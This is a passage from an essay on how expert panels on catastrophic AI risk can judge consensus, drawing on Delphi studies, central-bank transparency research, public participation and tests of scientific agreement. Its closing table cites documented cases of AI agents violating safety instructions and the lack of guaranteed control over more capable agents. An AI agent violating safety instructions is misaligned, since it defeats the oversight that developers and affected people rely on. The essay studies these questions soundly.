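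Readers also can't add the risks together, because experts rating different risks may have had the same disaster in mind. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, that could count both as a misuse of AI for weapons and as a result of its dangerous capabilities. The count of 18 is also uncertain. It includes false information, which averages 12.8% but has a 95% confidence interval of 8.9% to 18.1%. The team warns that small changes to the severity scale could move individual risks across the 10% line.

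These figures are averages, which is their most important limitation for a body that wants to declare consensus. An average of 10% could mean that every expert answered 10%, or that one in ten was certain of catastrophe and the rest ruled it out. The experts disagreed more about the likelihood of the catastrophic outcomes than about anything else on the severity scale. The team set a threshold for consensus on other questions, such as who is responsible for dealing with each risk, but not on severity. It would be wrong to quote the study as showing that experts agree on a 10% chance of catastrophe.

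The team reported its threshold for consensus inconsistently. At least 90% of answers had to fall within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and a certain share had to match the median exactly. That share is more than 60% in the main text but more than 50% in the supplement. A panel should settle its rule before it collects any answers, and then publish one version.

### Whether experts who converge have learned anything

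The researchers don't report how far the answers moved between rounds, so readers can't tell how much difference the feedback made. Their data is online, so someone else may be able to calculate the shift. But even a large shift would not show that the experts had learned from each other.

Suppose five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 64%, which averages 20%. They see that average and, without learning anything new about AI, each moves halfway towards it. Their answers are now 10.5%, 12.5%, 15%, 20% and 42%. The average is still 20%, but the gap between the highest and lowest answers has halved, from 63 points to 31.5, and the median has risen from 10% to 15%. Someone who saw only the second round would think the experts were much closer to agreement and, going by the median, more worried than their first answers showed.

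When the others in a group know more than you do, their answers are evidence, and it can be rational to move towards them. But imitation makes people's errors less independent, so the errors are less likely to cancel out. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* cites research showing that too much imitation does harm, even though some is rational. A panel therefore needs to find out whether its members moved because of the reasons they read or only because of the numbers.

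The 2026 study can't settle this, because participants saw histograms and written reasons together. Some were clearly reading the comments critically. One complained that other experts were overlooking how often users deliberately provoke AI systems into producing toxic material. Another quoted earlier comments and asked whether the harm from a biased system meant all the harm it did, or only the extra harm compared with a world without AI. An expert who hadn't thought of that question might reasonably have changed an answer after reading it. But the organisers chose which comments to publish, so these examples don't show how common such engagement was.

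To learn more about why its members converge, a panel could randomly show half of them only the anonymous reasons and the other half only the group's numbers. If those who saw only the numbers converged as much as those who saw only the reasons, the convergence would look more like conformity. The panel should also keep everyone's first answers, because the group can seem to converge when people with unusual views drop out. In the 2026 study, 58 of the 272 participants did not complete all three rounds.

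### Debate between opposed camps

A Delphi study can leave experts divided without revealing exactly why. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find the reasons. The forecasters who ran the 2022 tournament tried this in April and May 2023, after experts and superforecasters had ended the tournament still disagreeing widely. The resulting study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought together the small groups of concerned experts and sceptics described earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* introduces the study.

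Neither camp's estimates moved much, and they remained more than a factor of 150 apart. The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that the two sides did not disagree for lack of information or exposure to other views, since the project had supplied plenty of both. That seems broadly right, but two months of argument may not be enough to change a view someone has held for years. People recruited as sceptics may also feel that they are there to defend scepticism.

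The project did help to show where the disagreement was. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some of the sceptics saw a real chance of an AI catastrophe within the next thousand years, so for them at least part of the dispute was about timing. A panel could publish that finding, although nobody has a record of successfully forecasting a thousand years ahead.

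The 2026 Delphi study suggests that adversarial collaboration might resolve disagreements that its own method could not, but the 2023 result gives little support for this. A panel would do better to use adversarial collaboration to turn a vague disagreement about "AI risk" into specific ones, such as whether developers would notice a dangerous system in time.

### How much outsiders should see

A panel can publish its evidence and reasons, publish its members' votes, or let outsiders follow the deliberation. These have different effects, but people who ask for "transparency" often do not specify which they want.

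Publishing the evidence and reasons lets outsiders check the argument, as astrophysicists could check CERN's case for the safety of its collider. It doesn't require revealing who said what in a meeting, so it gives members little reason to hold back. An AI panel will have to withhold some material, such as instructions that would help someone build a biological weapon or records that a company supplied in confidence. It can still tell readers which conclusions depend on that material.

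Publishing the votes shows readers how large the minority was. If the panel also publishes names, employers and governments can see how their people voted. The FDA's committees accept this exposure, partly because the public suspects that experts collude with drug companies. An AI panel with members from the AI industry faces a similar suspicion, but those members might vote less freely if their employers could see their votes. Publishing the totals without names would avoid that pressure but would make individual members less accountable.

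The best evidence on making deliberation public comes from an unplanned change at the US central bank. Staff had recorded the Federal Open Market Committee's meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were then erased. In October 1993 the chair, Alan Greenspan, revealed under pressure from politicians that transcripts had been kept in the archives. The bank soon agreed to publish these, and those of future meetings, after a five-year delay. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought their words would stay private with what they said once they knew the transcripts would be published.

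Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements", and there is some evidence that he was right. In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) found that members became less inclined to voice disagreement with the chair once they knew that the transcripts would be published. But the study compares the periods before and after 1993, and the economy had also changed, so members may have had less to disagree about.

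Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) tried to deal with this in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* by comparing new members with experienced ones at the same meetings. Newcomers have more of a reputation to build, so publicity should affect them most. They used software to sort the transcripts by topic and analysed two parts of each meeting separately. In the first part, where members describe the state of the economy and can prepare their remarks, newcomers began to use more numbers and cover more topics. In the second, where members debate policy more spontaneously, newcomers began to interrupt less, cover fewer topics and use less dissenting language.

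So publicity seems to have made new members both better prepared and more timid. To weigh these effects, Hansen and colleagues measured how much each member's choice of topics influenced what other members discussed later. New members became more influential after 1993, especially with Greenspan. The researchers take this as a sign that better preparation did at least as much good as conformity did harm. The evidence is indirect, because people can follow a colleague's lead on what to discuss without reaching a better decision.

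Publicity can also make people stubborn. *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* presents a model in which committee members want outsiders to think well of their ability. If deliberation is private, members vote according to everything the group has learned, even when their votes are public. If deliberation is public too, members vote for the positions they started with. Less able members do this even when they think their first view was wrong, because changing sides in public would reveal their mistake. A panel on AI should avoid rules that punish people for changing their minds, because the subject is so unsettled.

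Critics of the UN panel want it to publish both its rules for reaching consensus and records of its deliberations. Publishing the records might make members much less candid, though publishing the rules would not. Delaying the records' release would not necessarily help, since the central bankers changed their behaviour even though nobody would read the transcripts for five years. Members who knew that outsiders would read the records could also settle the difficult questions privately before the meeting.

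At the central bank, publicity seems to have improved members' prepared remarks but inhibited the debate that followed. As a compromise, an AI panel could publish each member's written assessment of the evidence but keep the first discussion of those assessments private. It could then hold a simultaneous vote on each claim and publish the totals with the reasons on both sides. No one has tested this combination on an AI panel, but the UN members could try it on a few claims in their next report.

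## Giving the public a part

Publishing a panel's evidence and votes lets outsiders check its work but gives them no say in the verdict. People accept this for most scientific questions, because a public vote can't settle, for example, what a toxin does to the liver. But a verdict on catastrophic AI risk usually includes decisions about how much danger is acceptable and whose losses matter most, and knowing how AI works doesn't qualify anyone to make those decisions for everybody else.

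The 2026 Delphi study made a value judgment when it counted either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe. A different threshold would probably have changed the estimated chance of catastrophe a great deal. Engineers are no better qualified than other members of the public to judge how large a financial loss is as bad as a million deaths.

### The democratic objection

Critics of expert panels argue that risk assessment involves value judgments of this kind throughout. Stirling (2012), in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience*, points out that even when experts know the probabilities well, somebody has to decide which options to compare, how to weigh one sort of harm against another, and how much protection is enough. A regulator who asks what would be safest may get a very different answer from one who asks what would be safe enough, or merely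 no worse than the worst current practice.

Stirling reserves the word *risk* for cases where people feel they have good knowledge of both the possible outcomes and their probabilities. *Uncertainty* means there is no firm basis for the probabilities. *Ambiguity* means people disagree about what counts as harm, and may still disagree after the outcome has happened. *Ignorance* means no one has thought of some of the possible outcomes. A panel on AI faces uncertainty about how likely a loss of control is, and ambiguity about whether, say, a peaceful and prosperous world run largely by machines would be a catastrophe.

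Stirling thinks that in these conditions a single figure gives a false impression of confidence, and that a wider range of people may notice what specialists miss. His examples include the thinning of the ozone layer and the brain diseases related to "mad cow disease", where the early warnings came from outside formal risk assessment. This is a good argument for listening to outsiders, but they need not be lay people, since atmospheric chemists raised the alarm about ozone.

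Stirling says an assessment *closes down* a debate when it ends in one recommendation, and *opens up* a debate when it sets out several courses of action and the political implications of each. His earlier chapter, *Opening up or closing down?*, applies the distinction to both expert analysis and public participation. An AI panel would close down debate if it declared current safeguards adequate, and open it up if it reported how often the safeguards are likely to fail and which views about acceptable danger would lead someone to call them adequate.

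In *Technologies of Humility*, Jasanoff argues that governments should rethink how decision-makers, experts and citizens work together on what is unknown or uncertain. She suggests that assessments focus on framing, vulnerability, distribution and learning. For AI, framing might mean asking whether the problem is the systems themselves or the race between the companies building them. Assessing vulnerability and distribution means asking who would be hurt worst, and whether the people who bear the risks also get the benefits. Learning includes asking whether people draw the same lesson from an accident, which they often don't. A panel could estimate the probability of catastrophe accurately without addressing any of these questions.

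The objection is stronger when the experts have a stake in the answer, as CERN's physicists did. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000), a paper on earlier reviews of physics experiments, calls it "obviously unsatisfactory" that the acceptable risk of catastrophe should depend on the personal criteria of scientists the laboratories chose to consult. Those scientists may be sincere but unusually tolerant of danger. As physicists, they may also know little about risk analysis.

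In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) criticize their own field, the study of existential risk. They argue that a small group with uncommon moral views founded it and built those views into its definitions. Under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's influential definition, existential catastrophes include both nuclear extinction and a future in which humanity lives sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. Many people would presumably call the second a success. A panel that adopted this definition might have to class a permanent ban on advanced AI as a catastrophe, and readers who saw only the word "catastrophe" wouldn't know that it included such a ban.

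Cremer and Kemp argue for making decisions about such risks democratically. One of their reasons is that everyone's future is at stake, so anyone who wants to exclude some people's views needs a compelling argument. This reason doesn't depend on the public being well informed. Another is that large, varied groups make better judgments than small groups of similar people. That is less convincing for forecasts of AI catastrophe, where nobody has a track record.

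Third, democracy limits the harm that a response to risk can do. Governments have often used threats to justify emergency powers and then kept those powers. Bostrom has argued that some future technologies might require constant surveillance of everyone. Cremer and Kemp expect some people to welcome that remedy and others to be appalled by it. If a panel declares that catastrophe is close, a government could use that finding to justify measures the panel never discussed. This is a reason for wider oversight of the response, but it doesn't show that the public should help estimate the danger.

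### The reply from expertise

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans accepted that technical decisions had often been too exclusive, but worried that expertise would mean nothing if everyone's opinion on a technical question counted equally. They argued that the right to contribute to technical judgment should depend on relevant knowledge, whether or not the person has a qualification.

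The best-known example from Collins and Evans is the sheep farmers of Cumbria, in northern England, whose land received radioactive fallout from Chernobyl in 1986. Government scientists gave advice that ignored how the sheep grazed on the hills and how the farms worked, both of which the farmers understood better. Collins and Evans argued that the scientists should have listened to the farmers as experts without certificates, not as members of the public. On an AI panel, the equivalent might be a hospital administrator who knows what her staff do when a system fails, or a water engineer who knows which controls he could still work by hand.

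Collins and Evans give experts no extra rights in the political part of a decision, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Stirling concedes that some specialised questions, such as how common a disease is, are largely matters for expertise. Cremer and Kemp want to study what could cause extinction or a global catastrophe, which they think lends itself to scientific analysis, separately from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society. All of them could accept that security researchers should judge whether a safeguard works, and that the public should have a say in whether the remaining risk is worth taking.

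People would still argue about where the technical part ends. Experts who draw that line themselves may count too many questions as technical, often without noticing. For example, comparing the release of a model with and without safeguards looks technical, but whoever set up the comparison has already left out the option of not releasing the model. Before it starts, a panel can deal with some of this by publishing a list of the choices it has treated as technical and inviting people to challenge them.

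### Asilomar, 1975

Molecular biologists had to draw this line in the 1970s, when they learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked colleagues around the world to suspend certain experiments, because nobody knew whether an altered bacterium might escape and spread disease. About 140 people met for four days in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how the work could resume.

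Most of the participants were molecular biologists, and many wanted to do the experiments. The organisers invited a few lawyers and admitted some journalists, but they did not ask anyone to speak for the towns around the laboratories. They limited the agenda to safety and left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans.

The choice of guests probably helped with the technical work. The biologists agreed to match the strictness of containment to the estimated danger of each experiment, and to keep deferring the most hazardous ones. They also backed the use of weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, an idea that few outsiders could have assessed. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines in 1976, and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

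The same choice caused political trouble. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists had made public policy in private. In 1976, when Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA work, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the more hazardous experiments and asked a board of residents to review them. None of them worked on recombinant DNA. The board heard from scientists on both sides for several months, and in early 1977 it recommended allowing the work under the national guidelines with some extra safeguards. The council wrote this advice into local law.

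Stirling reports that some scientists fear public involvement will produce indiscriminate hostility to technology. The Cambridge board is a counterexample. Its members largely agreed with the biologists, and their approval carried more weight in the city than the biologists' own assurances had. But this is one case, from a university city where patient, well-educated volunteers are easy to find.

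The narrow agenda made agreement possible in four days, but the excluded questions remained. The Soviet Union secretly used genetic engineering in its weapons programme, and in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited. A discussion at Asilomar would probably not have prevented either. Still, outsiders who heard that scientists had dealt with the dangers of genetic engineering could easily have thought the agreement covered more than it did. An AI panel that leaves out military uses, as the UN panel must, risks a similar misunderstanding unless it repeats the exclusion wherever it states its conclusions.

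Asilomar is also a flattering precedent for AI companies. Most of the biologists worked in universities and depended on public grants, so the government could enforce the guidelines by withholding money. The government can't do this to companies that raise their own capital.

### How far experts and the public differ on AI

The democratic objection would matter less in practice if experts and the public wanted the same things from AI. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London emailed 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers online and analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. They compared some of the answers with a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public.

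| View | AI researchers | UK public |
|---|---|---|
| AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks | 87% | 57% |
| AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI will not have a positive impact on people's lives | Under 1% | 36% |

The two groups agreed much more about harms. Both put disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime in their top three. Next, the public chose worse customer service, while the researchers chose reduced social interaction.

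These comparisons are rough. The researchers came from 92 countries, while the members of the public all came from one, although O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial differences when they checked the British researchers separately. Only about 5% of the people they contacted completed the survey. Because 77% of the sample worked in universities or research organisations, the survey gives limited insight into the companies building the most advanced systems.

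The Pew Research Center found a similar gap in the United States. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared the views of 5,410 adults with those of 1,013 experts found through AI conferences. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. About half of the public, but only 15% of the experts, felt more concerned than excited. Yet majorities in both groups worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

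The gap over benefits matters even to a panel on catastrophe, because whether a danger is acceptable depends on what people get in return. A typical AI researcher expects much more benefit from the technology than a typical citizen does, and so might reasonably accept a higher chance of disaster. The two could disagree about whether to go ahead even if they agreed on how likely disaster is.

O'Donovan and colleagues, by contrast, want policymakers to concentrate on harms that already worry the public. They asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and only about 3% of the answers concerned existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%. They see this as a corrective to the emphasis on speculative, long-term risks.

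The 3% figure can't support that much. A researcher can think there is a one in ten chance of extinction and still name misuse as her main worry if she thinks misuse is certain. So the 3% is compatible with the 2023 survey, in which 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. O'Donovan and colleagues also counted worries about alignment and control, another 4%, separately from existential risk. Some of the malicious uses that respondents feared might be catastrophic too. The team criticises the 2023 survey for treating researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future. But if researchers lack such knowledge, a count of their worries is also weak evidence about which dangers deserve attention.

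Averages also hide disagreement within each group. O'Donovan and colleagues cite Bao and others' survey of 2,352 AI scientists, 41% of whom saw both high risks and high benefits. About 21% of the public did. A panel that presented experts as optimists and the public as worriers would misdescribe many people in both groups.

### Bringing the public in at different stages

Organisers can involve the public when framing the question, reviewing a draft, or judging the result. The stage they choose limits what people can change. Someone who comments on a finished draft can correct a sentence, but it's usually too late to ask why the panel studied extinction and not unemployment.

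| Method | Usual stage | What participants can change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written consultation | Commenting on a draft or proposal | Errors, omissions, wording | Attracts people who already know the subject |
| Consensus conference | Framing and judging | The questions experts must answer, and a lay verdict | Very small group, under pressure to agree |
| Citizens' assembly | Judging | Advice on what danger is acceptable | Governments may ignore it |

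A written consultation is cheap and open to everyone, but the respondents may not be typical. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports one run in 2024 for a study by the OECD, Oxford University and the Centre for the Governance of AI. It covered thresholds, the points beyond which developers should take extra precautions. The team invited 379 experts to respond to 98 statements, and 166 took part. Anyone could also answer six open questions on an OECD website, and 45 participants did.

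The 45 were not a cross-section of the public. They included Bengio and several other AI researchers, and at least three had also taken the expert survey. When the team asked for useful reading on thresholds, the most common recommendation was a paper that Schuett had co-written.

The consultation let people go beyond the fixed statements. Fourteen participants suggested thresholds based on where developers deploy a system and how many people it reaches, and one raised the danger of many AI agents interacting. On the main question, however, the two groups largely agreed that regulators should not rely only on the amount of computing power used in training. Schuett and colleagues report the themes but don't identify any conclusion that the consultation changed. The consultation also closed about two weeks after the expert survey opened, so late comments could not have altered the questions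 that the experts answered.

The experts only mildly supported involving the public. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), support for input averaged 1.43 for academic institutions, 1.12 for AI companies, 1.04 for the people most affected by the risks, and 0.66 for the public. Some participants doubted that the public had enough technical knowledge to contribute. That is a fair objection to involving the public in measuring what a model can do, but a weak objection to involving them in deciding how much danger to accept. The experts were neutral (−0.02) about basing risk thresholds on the dangers people accept in everyday life, such as driving, and slightly favoured using expert opinion instead (0.63).

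Denmark developed a method that gives lay people much more control. From 1987 the Danish Board of Technology, which advised parliament, held consensus conferences with about 15 citizens each. The citizens spent two weekends learning about a subject and choosing their questions, then put these to experts at a public conference of several days. They then wrote a report they could all accept. The first conference was about gene technology, and parliament followed its advice by leaving animal projects out of a national biotechnology programme. Parliament had set up the board and expected its reports, which must have helped the citizens' advice get attention.

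A lay panel that has to agree can appear more united than it is, just as an expert panel can. Stirling warns that inviting the public to take part can shut down discussion as effectively as a narrow risk assessment, especially when the organisers want a settled verdict. Fifteen citizens who disagree about AI could tell a government more by explaining why they disagree than by agreeing on a statement they can all tolerate.

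The organisers' choice of question can restrict a lay panel just as much. Levidow (2022) studied public exercises on genetically modified crops, which tended to focus on how to make the crops safe or acceptable and left alternatives aside. Some participants challenged these limits. The exercises helped somewhat to hold governments to account for their regulatory criteria, but not for their choices about which innovations to pursue. An assembly on AI would be restricted in the same way if its organisers asked how to make advanced systems safe but ruled out discussing whether to build them.

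Citizens' assemblies are larger, and organisers choose the members by lottery, usually adjusting for age, sex, education and region. This reduces the self-selection that distorts a written consultation, although people can still decline the invitation. Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI in early 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the EU. Sixty randomly chosen residents met over three weekends and wrote recommendations for Europe's AI policy. Negotiators had already agreed on the main terms of the EU's AI Act in December 2023, so the panel could not influence the most important European decision on AI of that period.

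The Cambridge residents had more effect than the Belgians, probably because the city council had stopped the experiments until it received their advice. An AI panel cannot stop a company from training a model, but its members could promise not to publish their report until they had answered each recommendation from an assembly. Readers could then at least see which ones the panel had rejected and why.

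A national assembly also can't accept a risk on behalf of people in other countries. Sixty Belgians can tell their government what danger they would accept, but people in Kenya would suffer from the same catastrophe. A UN panel would need members from many countries, interpreters, and much more time and money. The UN's experts wrote their first report in about six weeks, too quickly for even a small assembly to contribute. An assembly would be better suited to questions whose answers change slowly, such as how many deaths count as a catastrophe, or how much risk of one people would accept in exchange for better medicine. The experts could use its answers for several years while updating their estimates as the models change.

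## Tests for closing a debate

A citizens' assembly can advise a panel on how much danger people would accept, but the panel still has to decide which factual claims to treat as settled. Its members can't rely on their own confidence. For about thirty years, nearly all specialists wrongly believed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. Philosophers and sociologists have proposed better tests, based on factors such as why experts agree, how they handled the evidence, how many of them agree, and whose work they cite.

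### Why the experts agree

Researchers may agree because they know something, because they share a bias, or because they want to present a united front. In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, Miller argues that outsiders should infer knowledge only when it explains the agreement better than other explanations do. He thinks this is likely when the experts are socially diverse, they share standards and mean the same things by their terms, and several kinds of evidence seem to converge.

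Shared meanings matter because people can agree on a sentence without agreeing on what it claims. Miller's example is the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo. On one scholar's account, the delegates could all accept its final document because terms such as "women's empowerment" and "family planning" were open to different readings. Experts don't have to agree on every deeper question a claim raises. Physicists still argue about what quantum mechanics implies about reality, but they use the same equations and accept the same experimental results. A panel can check for shared meanings by asking each member separately what would prove the claim false. If the answers differ, the members are probably not judging the same claim.

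To check the second condition, a panel would list each kind of evidence, note the assumptions behind it, and assign someone to look for contrary results. Miller asks only for *apparent* convergence, meaning that the experts aren't ignoring or suppressing available evidence that seems to contradict the claim. He doesn't require proof that the evidence really converges, because scientists have no agreed method for combining different kinds of evidence, and reasonable methods can give different answers.

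Diversity protects against evidence that converges for the wrong reasons. If the people who accept a claim have different employers, funders and backgrounds, a single interest is less likely to explain their agreement. Miller compares this to randomising a drug trial, which guards against influences that nobody thought of as well as the obvious ones.

The ulcer case shows how diversity can fail, because different groups favoured the same mistake for different reasons. In 1954 an eminent scientist appeared to refute the theory that bacteria cause ulcers, and the theory's supporters had much lower standing. Physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive. Drug companies earned more from antacids that patients took for years than they could from a single course of antibiotics. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacterium to challenge the prevailing view,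 and he later shared a Nobel Prize with Robin Warren for their work.

Groups with different aims could still favor the same conclusion about AI risk. A safety charity may find it easier to raise money after an alarming result, and a developer may not mind that result if it makes its model look powerful. Investors and governments that want rapid growth may both prefer a reassuring result. A panel therefore needs to consider which conclusion each group's interests favor, as well as how many groups it has included.

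Miller treats all three conditions as matters of degree. He also stresses that a claim can fail them and still be true. When a claim fails them, the experts' agreement gives outsiders no additional reason to believe it, so they have to judge it by the evidence itself.

### How a conference handled the evidence

In *Three Criteria for Consensus Conferences*, Stegenga (2014) proposes criteria for judging meetings at which experts try to combine conflicting evidence. These criteria are more modest than the ideal test, which is whether the meeting reached the truth. Checking this independently would require more evidence, which the experts should have considered in the first place.

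The experts should consider all the relevant evidence, giving weaker evidence less weight instead of ignoring it. They should also judge that evidence in several ways. If a panel studying whether a chemical harms children only averaged the effects reported in different studies, the average would not show whether the human studies included only adults or the laboratory animals were unusually resistant. Finally, the meeting should narrow the range of its members' views. It has to do this through the evidence, because members could also converge by deferring to the oldest person in the group.

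Stegenga tests these criteria on two meetings. In 2006 the Public Health Agency of Canada brought together virologists, infectious-disease physicians, epidemiologists and occupational health experts to decide whether influenza spreads mainly by touch or can travel long distances through the air. They spent two days on the evidence, which included mathematical models, animal experiments and accounts of outbreaks on aeroplanes, but did not settle the question. Similar meetings in the United States, in Britain and at the World Health Organization did not settle it either.

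The Canadian meeting also shows that adding a discipline can reduce the evidence a group takes seriously. Some of the physicians were convinced only by randomised trials, but it would be unethical to run a trial that deliberately gives people a dangerous infection. An AI panel could have the same problem with a member who accepts only controlled experiments, because nobody can run a controlled experiment on a catastrophe.

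At the other meeting, in the 1950s, American geneticists tried to estimate how much radiation people could safely receive. They considered evolutionary theory, mathematical models and data from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but their estimates of the danger still differed by a factor of more than a thousand. Their public report nevertheless claimed "no disagreement as to fundamental conclusions". According to the historian John Beatty, whose research both Stegenga and Miller use, the geneticists feared that looking divided would let physicists take over the subject, and they doubted that the public could cope with uncertainty.

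A panel can show whether deliberation brought its members closer to agreement by publishing the spread of their private estimates before and after. If the spread has not narrowed, the panel has no new agreement to announce. Stegenga doesn't specify how much narrowing is enough, and two cases are too few to establish how often conferences achieve it.

### The conferences of the National Institutes of Health

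The best-known series of consensus meetings began after the US Congress became alarmed in 1976 at the rising cost of health care, according to *The issue of framing and consensus conferences*. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) responded with "consensus development conferences", at which experts deliberated for three or four days on the safety and effectiveness of a technology such as dental implants. The NIH had issued 118 consensus statements by 2007.

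The philosopher Miriam Solomon examined these conferences, and Stegenga summarises her findings. Several met after researchers had already made up their minds. For example, a 1994 conference on the bacterium that causes ulcers and a 2002 conference on hepatitis C seemed to produce agreement that specialists had reached some time earlier. Solomon thinks a conference could settle a debate only in the short period after the evidence becomes sufficient and before the field notices that it is. Any earlier, the evidence would be too contentious.

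That argument may be too simple. Specialists often hold different pieces of the evidence, so the evidence as a whole can be sufficient for years before anyone puts it together, which would make the useful period longer. Solomon also pointed out that nobody had checked whether the NIH conferences produced more accurate verdicts than other methods, so it is hard to say how often they helped.

If the specialists had already agreed, the conferences probably served mainly to tell everyone else. The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* describes them as a way to make medical practices socially acceptable when expertise alone couldn't settle questions with a social dimension. Telling people what specialists agree on can be valuable. In 1994, for example, an official statement could have persuaded a family doctor who hadn't followed the research on stomach bacteria to prescribe antibiotics.

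A panel on AI should be clear about whether it is announcing an existing consensus or trying to form one. If researchers already accept a claim, the panel needs evidence of their agreement and a good way to publicise it. If they don't, a few days of meetings are unlikely to create a consensus that outsiders should trust.

### How many scientists agree

Panels that wait for unanimity may wait forever. Miller imagines 100 people who each have a 95% chance of accepting a claim. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them accept it is:

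0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006

If each member of a 100-person panel independently has a 95% chance of accepting a claim, the chance that all of them accept it is about 0.6%, while the chance that at least 90 do is about 99%. On a panel of 40, the size of the UN's, all the members would accept the claim only about 13% of the time.

The philosopher Peter Vickers has proposed a threshold of 95% agreement, provided that the scientific community is large, international and diverse. A panel of 40 hand-picked members can't show that a community meets this standard, so somebody has to survey the community itself. Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024) built a method for doing so in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*. They asked scientists to rate a single statement on a five-point scale, which takes about ten seconds. Nearly every invitation came from a colleague at the scientist's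 own institution, because people are more likely to answer someone they work with.

In June 2023 the team asked 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries whether science had put it "beyond reasonable doubt" that a virus causes COVID-19. About a third (6,807) replied, a much higher rate than in most surveys of scientists, and 93.2% of them agreed.

A claim roughly as secure as any in recent medicine fell short of 95% agreement. It would have passed if the organisers had stopped the survey halfway, when agreement stood at 95.2%. The figures imply that only about 89% of the later respondents agreed. A survey that closes early or draws few responses may therefore overstate a consensus.

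Wording mattered even more. At CONICET, Argentina's main public research institution, only 78% agreed at first that a virus causes the disease "beyond reasonable doubt". The team suspected that this phrase sounded odd to Argentine scientists, or that an invitation from a philosopher had made them more sceptical. Six months later, it asked whether scientific evidence "shows us" that a virus causes the disease, and 142 of 143 respondents agreed. The increase presumably didn't reflect a change in the scientists' views about the virus.

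Vickers and colleagues conclude that about 93% agreement is a reasonable baseline for a solid consensus on a statement worded this strictly. Some respondents will always be careless or contrary, or think that science should never call anything certain. This baseline seems more sensible than a fixed 95%. A panel surveying AI researchers could set its own baseline by including a statement that hardly any of them dispute, then compare the result with agreement on the claim about risk.

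A high score is also not enough by itself. If ulcer specialists had been surveyed in 1975, the theory that acid causes ulcers might easily have passed the 95% test. Diversity is supposed to prevent such mistakes, but this one suited groups with quite different interests. The test therefore works best after a panel has examined the evidence, as a check on whether scientists outside the panel accept its conclusion.

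### Whom the researchers cite

Shwed and Bearman (2010), in *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation*, looked for signs of agreement in scientists' published papers rather than in survey answers. They treated the papers on a question as a network linked by citations. When researchers are divided, they mostly cite papers on their own side, so the network splits into clusters. As they reach a consensus, these divisions become less important to the network's structure. Shwed and Bearman tested the method on claims that scientists now treat as facts, including that smoking causes cancer and that coffee does not.

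Modularity measures how divided a citation network is by comparing the share of links that fall inside clusters with the share expected by chance. Suppose a network has 100 links and two clusters of equal size. Chance would put about half the links inside the clusters. If 90 links are inside them, modularity is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. If researchers later cite across the divide so often that only 60 links are inside, it falls to 0.10.

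This method doesn't need experts to judge whether other experts agree, so a panel's organisers can't influence the result by choosing the members. It can also show how a field is changing. In *Symmetry Is Beautiful*, a reply to critics, Shwed and Bearman describe climate research as a spiral, in which researchers answer one question and quickly move on to new ones. Researchers studying smoking in the 1950s kept returning to the same questions. Research on autism and vaccines followed a flat pattern, because scientists were responding to irrelevant criticism from outside.

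Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark objected in *Detecting Communities through Network Data* (2012) that Shwed and Bearman treated a lack of citations as a sign of disagreement and did not separate favourable citations from unfavourable ones. Two camps that constantly attacked each other's papers would therefore appear well connected, and two groups of specialists who had never heard of each other would appear to disagree.

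*Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields* gives another reason for caution. It tracked modularity in two decades of papers from two HIV/AIDS journals, linking papers that shared references. Modularity generally rose, but it dropped sharply in the late 1990s after the journals began to label articles by discipline. New labels can't have settled the scientific questions, so the measure must partly reflect how researchers find each other's work.

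This test doesn't currently suit AI safety well. Field found that many AI researchers don't know the basic terms of safety research, so their papers would be unlikely to cite it. Modularity would be high even if many of them would accept safety researchers' ideas once they understood them. Developers also publish important findings in reports and blog posts that citation databases may miss. A falling score would be mildly encouraging, but a panel shouldn't close a debate because of it.

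### Applying the tests to three claims about AI

The tests combine into five questions, which the table applies to the earlier sample claims: (a) that AI agents have violated safety instructions in documented cases, (b) that no known method guarantees control of more capable agents, and (c) that the probability of catastrophe by a given date exceeds a given figure.

| Question | (a) Violations | (b) No guaranteed control | (c) Probability |
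|---|---|---|---|
| Do the experts share meanings and standards of evidence? | Yes, if the claim leaves out motive | Not until the panel defines "guarantees" and "control" | No |
| Have they considered all the relevant evidence and judged it in several ways? | Enough of it, though developers hold many logs | Mostly, except for unpublished methods | They can, but little of it bears directly on the figure |
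| Do several kinds of evidence converge? | Yes | Partly | No |
| Do people with different interests accept the claim? | Probably | Some do | No |
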